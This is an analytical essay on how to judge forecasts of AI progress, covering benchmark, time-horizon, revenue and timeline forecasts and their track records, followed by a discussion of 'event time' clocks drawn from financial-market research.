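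Statisticians can estimate how much such forecasts are worth. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions count as 1.9, and even a thousand questions count as fewer than two. Someone with twenty successful forecasts from a year of fast progress may have been right about one thing, that progress would be fast. Forecasts for June, September and December of the same year overlap too, because a shock in May affects all three.

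This also makes calibration hard to judge. A well-calibrated forecaster could easily miss on most of their 80% ranges in one year and on none in the next. Distinguishing a good forecaster from a persistent optimist about AI progress requires a record that covers several changes of pace, including slowdowns.

### Questions without a clean answer

Benchmarks often saturate before a forecast's target date. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody in 2025 could forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027, because tests hard enough for those systems did not exist yet. By spring 2026, time horizons had a similar problem. Lee explained that the interval for the leading model was so wide that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

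Saturation also distorts the record of forecast accuracy, because measurement fails when progress is fast. In March, Cotra expected horizons above 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure them. If METR had published nothing above 16 hours, traders who bet on low horizons could have won because no higher measurement existed. If the organisers had cancelled the question instead, a correct forecast of rapid progress would not have been scored.

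Some questions leave too much to the judge. The Manifold question on doubling times allows a new suite if it is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". This rule is better than none, but the judge still has to decide what counts as comparable.

Even a precise forecast can't be scored unless the forecaster names the test. On OpenAI's in-house research tasks, the 50% horizon was only about 2.2 hours in October 2026. The seven-hour forecast from March 2025 was 1.7 doublings too high on those tasks, but 1.9 doublings too low on METR's. If the forecaster had predicted only "seven hours of work", the forecast could be judged too high or too low, and the forecaster could claim success by choosing a test with a result in between.

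Many forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are conditional on companies not deliberately slowing down. If companies do slow down, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, and a forecaster whose date passes may be tempted to call a minor delay a slowdown. Defining the condition precisely and giving it its own probability helps. Someone who gives a 60% chance of no slowdown, and a 70% chance of the event if there is none, implies at least a 42% chance of the event overall, which a scorer can check whether or not companies slow down.

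People also remember accurate forecasts better than inaccurate ones. If twenty people pick doubling times at random between three and seven months, the closest will typically be only about three days off. That forecast is the one likely to circulate afterwards, and it will look like insight. The same happens when one person makes many predictions and later quotes the best. To prevent this, forecasters need to publish dated predictions with probabilities, and scorers need to average over all of them, including the forgotten ones.

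## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

A few groups have published dated forecasts of AI progress and later graded them in public. The oldest of these records began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

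### Benchmark scores

One of the four benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. The actual score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, about three years ahead of the forecast. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best system reached about 68%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) places both results in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast. Only robustness, the ability to classify images altered to fool the model, improved more slowly than forecast.

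The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text. Google released the result on the day the question closed. Before Minerva, the record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Scores on a hard new benchmark can jump like this, so the forecasters' main mistake was giving ranges that were too narrow.

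The error was partly due to Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecast and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

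Forecasts for June 2023 were better. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with other people's. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again, although they had a month longer. Steinhardt also graded his reasoning and found that he had foreseen most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data.

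AI companies often know a model's benchmark score long before forecasters do. One participant did not answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong forecasting record) made predictions and tried to persuade one another. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, which AI had passed by June 2023. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

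| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. The actual evidence is much weaker, because general progress in language models drove all four results. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

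One survey's forecasts for 2025 were much closer. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for the end of the year. It recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes. The last column below divides the forecast gain by the actual gain.

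| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
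| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

On average, the median forecaster predicted 90% of the gain. Forecasting was easier for people who knew that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

The reasons forecasters gave help explain their largest miss, which was on Cybench. Several argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some assumed that scores would climb quickly to the benchmark's ceiling of about 90%. A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the highest average score possible given the information in the survey.

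People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than people who expected them later. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same 421 people did worse on questions about AI's effects. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected figure. Measured in doublings, about half of the error came from the outdated starting figure and about half from underestimating growth.

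Forecasts of AI risk were also too low. OpenAI rated its models' risk in several areas, and forecasters estimated the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Many forecasters had doubted that AI would give people without expertise meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats.

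By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on questions like these partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median forecast in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

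Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. At that rate, the chance of another solution in any two years is about 8%, with or without AI. The median expert's forecast of 10% for 2027 was only slightly higher.

People who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics replied that the problems needed new concepts, which they doubted current models could produce.

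By 26 June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold had become more optimistic. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects their predictions, shows a 23% chance that Anthropic alone would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which he had found with the company's AI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

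One proof is not enough to show that the panel was badly calibrated. Some of the low forecasts may also have been about the award of the prize rather than the proof itself. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and a number of panellists thought this made success by 2027 almost impossible, whatever the technology could do.

### Time horizons at the end of 2026

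LEAP asked about METR's time horizons in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

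The experts' forecast matches the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours, that rate gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, while doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. The experts expected much slower growth in the longer term. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so this implies a doubling time of about 20 months, almost three times the long-run figure. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

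In January, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's suite at least once, and four of them reliably.

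Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours in November. Taking that figure at face value, the January forecast was 0.2 doublings too low and the March forecast was at least 1.9 doublings too high. At METR's latest growth rate, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year, six weeks later. The January forecast would still be closer, and both figures are within its original range of 15 to 40 hours.

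The new task suite makes this comparison uncertain. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it should have been about 68 hours by November. But the February horizon may have been well under 12 hours, since the low end of METR's interval was about 5. In that case the January forecast was good, and Cotra overreacted to one noisy estimate. Or the November tasks may be harder for AI than older tasks that take people equally long. The horizon on the old scale would then be closer to 68 hours, and the March forecast would be the better one. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 on both suites would help show which explanation is right.

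The January forecast was also made before METR first changed its task suite that year. The change raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by a factor of about 1.55. If it affected later models equally, 24 hours on the suite Cotra had in mind would correspond to about 37 hours on the suite that replaced it.

Cotra also made ten qualitative predictions in January. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she decided this prediction had failed after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

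### The biological-anchors report

Cotra's best-known forecast is her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated when AI would match human intelligence. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system using comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs. The largest, about 10^45 operations, was her estimate of all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected the growth of effective compute to find when it would meet the requirement. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

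Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, examines what went wrong with the Bio Anchors forecast. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold a year, because available computing power grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms made it three times as efficient each year.

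Cotra's forecasts were close on companies' willingness to spend and the price of computing power, but they did not account for training runs getting longer. The largest error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to become only 30% more efficient a year.

She had based that figure mainly on one study of six image-recognition models. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a broad goal to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

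Alexander describes the gap the model has to cross as about twelve factors of ten, so even small differences in the growth rate matter. Crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Nobody can check Cotra's date yet, because AI of the kind she described has not arrived. Alexander notes that 2030 agrees with current opinion, but that is much weaker evidence than agreement with an outcome. Her method predicted the expansion of computing power well, but one poorly researched rate shifted the answer by more than a decade. Her forecast was also overconfident, since she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research had objected that the model's range was too narrow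 because it used single values for uncertain rates.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a different explanation, that social pressure may have favoured a respectable-sounding date and that if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision, to about 2040, moved in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation, not new events. However, she made that revision before ChatGPT made short timelines popular.

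Alexander replied that the study Cotra used was the only one of its kind available. Even if she had used the study's rate unchanged, effective compute in her model would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, less than half of what Epoch AI measured. This supports Alexander on the algorithms, but social pressure could still have influenced other parts of her forecast, because her revision listed about five other changes that each brought the date forward.

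### The AI 2027 authors

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since publishing *AI 2027*. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay, and the November update went much further. The table gives median dates for Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, and for Lifland.

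| Time of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder target than full automation of coding, so the November change is larger than the years alone suggest.

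Part of the early-2026 revision was a response to new data. Kokotajlo had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but lowered this to four months after METR's new suite and newer models showed faster growth. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for full automation of coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the lower threshold brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

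In the same update, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, so a stage that takes a year in the scenario would take about a year and a half. At that pace, full automation of coding would arrive in 2028.

By November the group considered reality to be ahead of the scenario in one respect, the speed-up from AI at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues put this 1.7-fold speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, and disclosed that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given it less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since staff at the leading companies had been saying for some time that AI research was speeding up.

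The early-2026 grade covers the scenario's predictions as a whole, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research and depends on an estimate with a wide range. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, which would have surprised the forecasters far less. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

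Naam finds the *AI 2027* scenario far too optimistic about the length of tasks AI can complete. In his version of its chart, AI should by now complete software tasks that take people months. He calculates that this is more than 100 times as long as the real research tasks that agents complete at AI companies, a gap of almost seven doublings. He acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team had expected some gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

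*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. It greatly overestimated growth in the length of real tasks AI can complete, but may have underestimated how much AI helps with research. Its forecasters have done better than people who expected little change, but they have changed their predictions a lot. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Lifland went from expecting automated coders in 2032 to expecting superhuman researchers in 2027.

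### Forecasts that expected too much

Researchers have overestimated AI progress since the field began. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost 30 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He and Newell were judging from a handful of early programs that played games or proved simple theorems, because they had no capability trend to extrapolate.

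Forecasts of self-driving cars failed in a similar way. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first small service in 2025. Stuart Russell's forecast that self-driving cars would cover 90% of miles driven in the United States by 2025 or 2030 already looks too early. Both men had to predict how fast companies would deploy the technology, which depends on safety, regulation and the cost of replacing vehicles as well as on what AI can do.

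XPT participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI results alone are therefore poor evidence that experts forecast better.

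### Extrapolation against expert judgement

The tournament provides the most direct comparison between people and simple algorithms. The Forecasting Research Institute scored both on the same questions, using one algorithm that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. On average, individual superforecasters and experts beat neither algorithm. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

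The result covers questions that resolved within about three years, and most of them were not about AI. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which are the easiest cases for a simple algorithm. An algorithm that predicted no change would have badly underestimated progress on the MATH or MMLU benchmarks.

When a measure has several years of history, extending its trend for about a year has matched good human judgement. Cotra's January forecast stayed close to the long-run trend, and her small upward adjustment brought it nearer to the 27 hours that METR reported. In the AI Digest survey, the people who got Cybench wrong included those who ignored its trend. Extrapolation failed on revenue, though. Even tripling the corrected starting figure, which is at the high end of the growth rates many respondents used, gives $19.2 billion, far below the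 outcome.

For forecasts over a year or two, which trend forecasters chose mattered more than whether they relied on trends or experts. Extrapolating from March 2025 with a seven-month doubling time gave about a quarter of the time horizon that METR reported in November 2026, while a four-month doubling time came close. Choosing between the two rates still requires judgement. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts used a rate close to the slower one, and AI almost reached their year-end forecast within three weeks of the survey's opening.

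A new benchmark often has no trend to extend. In 2021, MATH had only a few results, all very low. Forecasters could have looked at how scores on similar benchmarks had risen after their release, as one commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested. For example, the best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

For forecasts five or six years ahead, the evidence comes mostly from the biological-anchors report, which combined trend extrapolation with expert judgement. Extending trends in spending and chip prices worked well. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress came from a short record on an unsuitable task, and expert judgement then made the estimate worse. One report is not enough to show which method is better at that range. The only forecasts several decades ahead that can be graded are judgements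 like Simon's, which predicted advances far too early.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are another sign of bias. A forecaster who uses all the available information should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier should move it now. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, which is consistent with this rule. LEAP's panel has only one repeated question. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, its experts raised their average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. A single upward revision could be a response to news rather than a sign of bias.

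Forecasters' accuracy over a few years has also been little help in deciding whose longer-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

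## Event time: counting events instead of months

Many of the forecasts that went wrong misjudged the pace of progress. One response is to plot progress against a count of events, such as model releases, solved problems or trades on a stock exchange, instead of against calendar time.

Event time is N(t), the number of events of a specified kind that have happened by date t. It goes up by one at each event and does not change between events. Chess players use event time when they say that White went wrong on move 30, which may have come one hour into the game or four.

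People often confuse the counter with its rate, which is the number of events in an interval divided by the interval's length:

rate = (N(t + Δ) − N(t)) / Δ

If a company released its 12th model in March and its 15th in September, the counter shows 15 in September and the rate is six a year. Someone who proposes measuring AI progress in events, and then points out that this year has had more events than last year, is using the rate, so the calendar is still part of the measurement. The link between the counter and the calendar is

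progress per month = progress per event × events per month

A chart against N(t), the number of events up to time t, shows progress per event separately from the pace of events, while a chart against dates shows only the product of the two. Separating them is useful if progress per event is steadier than the pace of events.

### Trading on an event clock

Event time works well in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. A former trader at one such firm describes in an online essay how it graded its trades at the end of each day. The firm counted every trade, cancelled bid and updated offer in a stock as one event, and checked the price 1,000 events after each purchase. Checking it after ten seconds would have been a poor test, because thousands of trades in a popular stock like Nvidia can take place in that time, while the price of an obscure stock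 may not change once. A thousand events took milliseconds for some stocks and minutes for others, but counting them let the firm compare its results across all stocks.

The gaps between events vary widely even within one stock. In *There's more to volatility than volume*, Gillemot, Farmer and Lillo cut the price record of the drug maker AstraZeneca into stretches of 24 transactions. The average stretch lasted 15 minutes, the shortest 14 seconds and the longest 159 minutes.

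Other traders count the quantity traded. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *The Volume Clock*, give the example of a firm that aims to replace its whole stock of futures every time the market has traded another 50,000 contracts, however long that takes. They say that measuring time this way removes most of the regular daily pattern of busy and quiet hours, makes successive price changes more nearly independent, and brings their distribution closer to a bell curve. For futures on the S&P 500 share index from 2008 to 2010, price changes over equal volumes were closer to a bell curve than price changes over equal time intervals, though they did not match it.

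### Clark's theory of the trading clock

The theory behind these clocks began with a puzzle about price changes. If the price change in a day is the sum of many small independent changes, it should follow a bell curve, but real price changes include more tiny and more huge movements than a bell curve predicts. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. For 1,000 days of cotton futures prices from 1947 to 1950, the kurtosis was 19.5.

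The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had proposed that the small changes have infinite variance. Clark (1971), in *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices*, offered a simpler explanation: the number of small changes differs from day to day, because news reaches traders at an uneven rate. He wrote the price as X(T(t)), where X is an ordinary random walk and T(t) is a clock that runs fast on busy days and slowly on quiet ones. If v is the number of steps the clock takes in a day, and a is the average of v, then

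kurtosis = 3 · (1 + variance of v / a²)

Suppose that the price makes one small change on half of all days and nine on the other half. The number of changes per day has an average of 5 and a variance of 16, so the kurtosis of the daily price change is 3 × (1 + 16/25), or about 4.9, although every small change comes from the same bell curve. Variation in the number of changes per day is therefore enough to produce extreme days.

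To test this, Clark used trading volume as the clock. He sorted the 1,000 days by volume into 20 groups of 50, so that the clock ran at roughly the same speed within each group, and did the same with another 1,000 days from the 1950s. In 29 of the 40 groups, the kurtosis was close enough to 3 for chance to explain the difference. Comparing only days of similar volume removed much of the excess kurtosis.

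Clark's data also show that raw volume is not a good clock. When volume doubled, the variance in price rose about 4.5-fold, whereas it would only have doubled if each unit of volume were an equal event. Volume in his first sample also varied too little from day to day. With that variation, the formula above gives a kurtosis of about 4, far below the actual 19.5. A unit of volume evidently moved the price much more on busy days than on quiet ones.

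Later researchers looked for a better event to count. Ané and Geman (2000), in *Order flow, transaction clock and normality of asset returns*, reported that counting trades, regardless of their size, gave an almost perfect bell curve for returns. *Stochastic volatility of financial markets as the fluctuating rate of trading* also found that price changes over a fixed number of trades roughly follow a bell curve. *Econophysics* (2009) gives a formula for this view, in which the variance of price changes over a period is proportional to the number of trades in it.

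Others could not confirm the result. Murphy and Izzeldin, in *Order Flow, Transaction Clock, and Normality of Asset Returns*, found no bell curve in their own data after adjusting for the number of trades. They also showed that Ané and Geman's method could not accurately recover the properties of the hidden clock. Gillemot and colleagues repeated the test on the same two stocks, Cisco and Intel, and got distributions that differed from a bell curve by more than chance could explain.

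Gillemot and colleagues also ran a more general test on 60 sets of stock data from New York and London. For each set, they built an artificial price history that kept the real number of trades in every 15-minute interval but drew each trade's price change at random from the whole record. If the number of trades determined how much prices swing, the artificial prices should have swung at the same times as the real ones. The average correlation between the artificial and real swings was only 6% to 17%. When they measured real prices over equal numbers of trades instead, the correlation with the swings in ordinary time was 35% to 49%. Prices had calm and wild periods even when the number of trades was held constant, so how far each trade moved the price mattered more than how many trades there were.

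The size of an event may also depend on how quickly events follow one another. Angstmann and Gebbie (2026), in *Non-unique time and market incompleteness*, review research which found that trades move the price more when they come close together. They conclude that calendar time, the number of trades and trading volume are not interchangeable, and that choosing among them is a modelling decision the data do not settle. Fifty years of work on markets, with millions of precisely recorded events, has not produced an agreed measure of time, so a count of AI breakthroughs is unlikely to be one without further argument.

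### Counting history in life-years

The former trader's essay extends event time from markets to all of human history, which it measures in life-years (one person living for one calendar year). It estimates that humanity has lived a little over 1.6 trillion life-years, half of them after 1500, a quarter after 1945 and a tenth after 2003. Each new calendar year adds about 0.5% to the total, and the next 50 years will add about a quarter of the total so far. The recent past makes up far more of history in life-years than in calendar years, and the essay gives this as a reason why history seems to speed up.

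*A timeline of human experience*, a similar calculation on a personal website, puts the midpoint at 1300 instead of 1500. With about 400 million people alive, those two centuries contained roughly 80 billion life-years, or 5% of the total, so a modest disagreement about population in ancient times can move the midpoint by 200 years. Such details do not change the broader pattern that a large share of all human life falls in the last few centuries.

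A more serious difficulty is that a life-year is not an event in the sense that a trade is. The total is

L(t) = ∫ P(s) ds

where P(s) is the population at time s, so it is calendar time weighted by population. The counter rises by eight billion a year as long as eight billion people are alive, whether they invent the steam engine or nothing at all. If the population stayed constant, the life-year clock would run exactly like a calendar. It could measure progress only if each life-year brought about the same number of discoveries, which the calculation assumes away by leaving discoveries out.

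Scott Alexander distinguishes these possibilities in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. The writer Freddie deBoer had argued that people should not expect the most important events in history to fall within their own lifetimes. Alexander replies that this depends on what the events are spread over.

| Kind of event | Spread evenly over | Chance that the largest so far falls in a lifetime today |
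|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strikes | Calendar years | 0.03% |
| Great playwrights | People | About 7% |
| Great inventions | Technological and economic advances | About 15% |

Alexander's figure for inventions is his best guess, because nobody has a direct count. He tried world economic output as a substitute. About 66% of all growth measured in dollars has happened since deBoer's birth, compared with about 20% on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. Alexander prefers the logarithmic scale, since adding 100 bushels to a yield of 10,000 matters less than raising a yield from 10 bushels to 100. Charts of AI capability also depend on the choice of units.

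### The argument for event time

The case for plotting capability against events rests on three premises:

1. Capability changes through events, such as the release of a new model or the discovery of a new method, and not through the mere passing of time.
2. The events are comparable in size, so that ten of them bring about as much progress as another ten.
3. The counter identifies events in the same way in every period.

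If all three premises hold, the number of events tracks progress better than the number of months. Stock exchanges meet the third premise almost perfectly, because a computer logs every trade by the same rule. Lists of historical and AI breakthroughs meet it less well, because people compile them afterwards.

To test the first premise, suppose two fields of research make the same ten advances in the same order, but one takes a year and the other takes ten. Plotted against the number of advances, their progress is identical. This plot helps show what each advance achieved because it leaves out differences in money and staff. But it doesn't show when the 11th advance will come, which is probably in about five weeks in the fast field and about a year in the slow one.

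During the slow field's nine extra years, computer chips also get cheaper, users find better ways of working with existing tools, and governments pass laws. By the tenth advance, the same invention may be able to do more in the slow field than in the fast one. So the first premise is an approximation, and it gets less accurate as the gaps between events get longer. AI users also get better results from a released model by giving it better software, and a count of releases leaves out those gains.

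In the second thought experiment, a company's best model improves from a one-hour time horizon to a 16-hour one within a year, which is four doublings. The company can ship this improvement as two versions or as eight.

| | Two versions | Eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of the year | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Doublings per version | 2 | 0.5 |
| Versions per year | 2 | 8 |
| Doublings per year | 4 | 4 |

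The two release plans look the same on a calendar chart. On an event chart, the company with eight releases appears to make a quarter as much progress per release. If a company switches from two releases a year to eight, anyone counting releases will think progress has sped up fourfold when it hasn't. A forecaster who kept expecting two doublings per release would predict 16 doublings in the following year instead of four, or a 65,000-fold increase instead of a 16-fold one.

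This example breaks the second premise, and usually the third as well. Companies decide what deserves a new version number, and they can change their criteria. Each company also counts its own models separately, so a firm's tenth model and a rival's tenth model may have come out two years apart. Event time therefore gives no common axis for comparing them unless someone merges the lists, which requires deciding whose releases count.

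### Events defined by the progress they bring

An obvious solution is to ignore version numbers and count only improvements of a fixed size, such as each doubling of the time horizon, so that every event is the same size by definition. The table shows the result for three imaginary histories.

| History | Months at which the horizon doubles | Horizon after three events | Progress per event |
|---|---|---|---|
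| Steady | 6, 12, 18 | 8× | One doubling |
| Speeding up | 6, 9, 10.5 | 8× | One doubling |
| Stalling | 6, 18, 42 | 8× | One doubling |

All three histories give the same straight line when plotted against events, as any history would, because the definition of an event guarantees it. The line therefore has no predictive value. The histories differ only in the calendar dates in the second column.

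Calling a year of fast development "two years of progress", as people might after reading METR's estimate for Anthropic, is somewhat similar. The unit is the progress made in an average earlier year, so progress per unit is constant by definition. The informative part is how much calendar time each unit takes.

In finance, *Asset prices are Brownian Motion* (Geman, Madan and Yor, 2000) shows that a change of clock can always make price changes follow a bell curve, so the existence of such a clock is not evidence about markets. The paper's claim is informative because it also relates the clock to something measured separately, the arrival of orders weighted by size. Clark did the same with trading volume, so his prediction that variance would be proportional to volume could be tested, and it failed.

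To be useful for forecasting AI, an event must likewise be recognizable without measuring the progress it is supposed to explain. A tenfold increase in training compute would qualify, and so would a release, if every company followed the same rule for what counts as one. Forecasters could then use data to test whether each such event brings a constant gain in capability.

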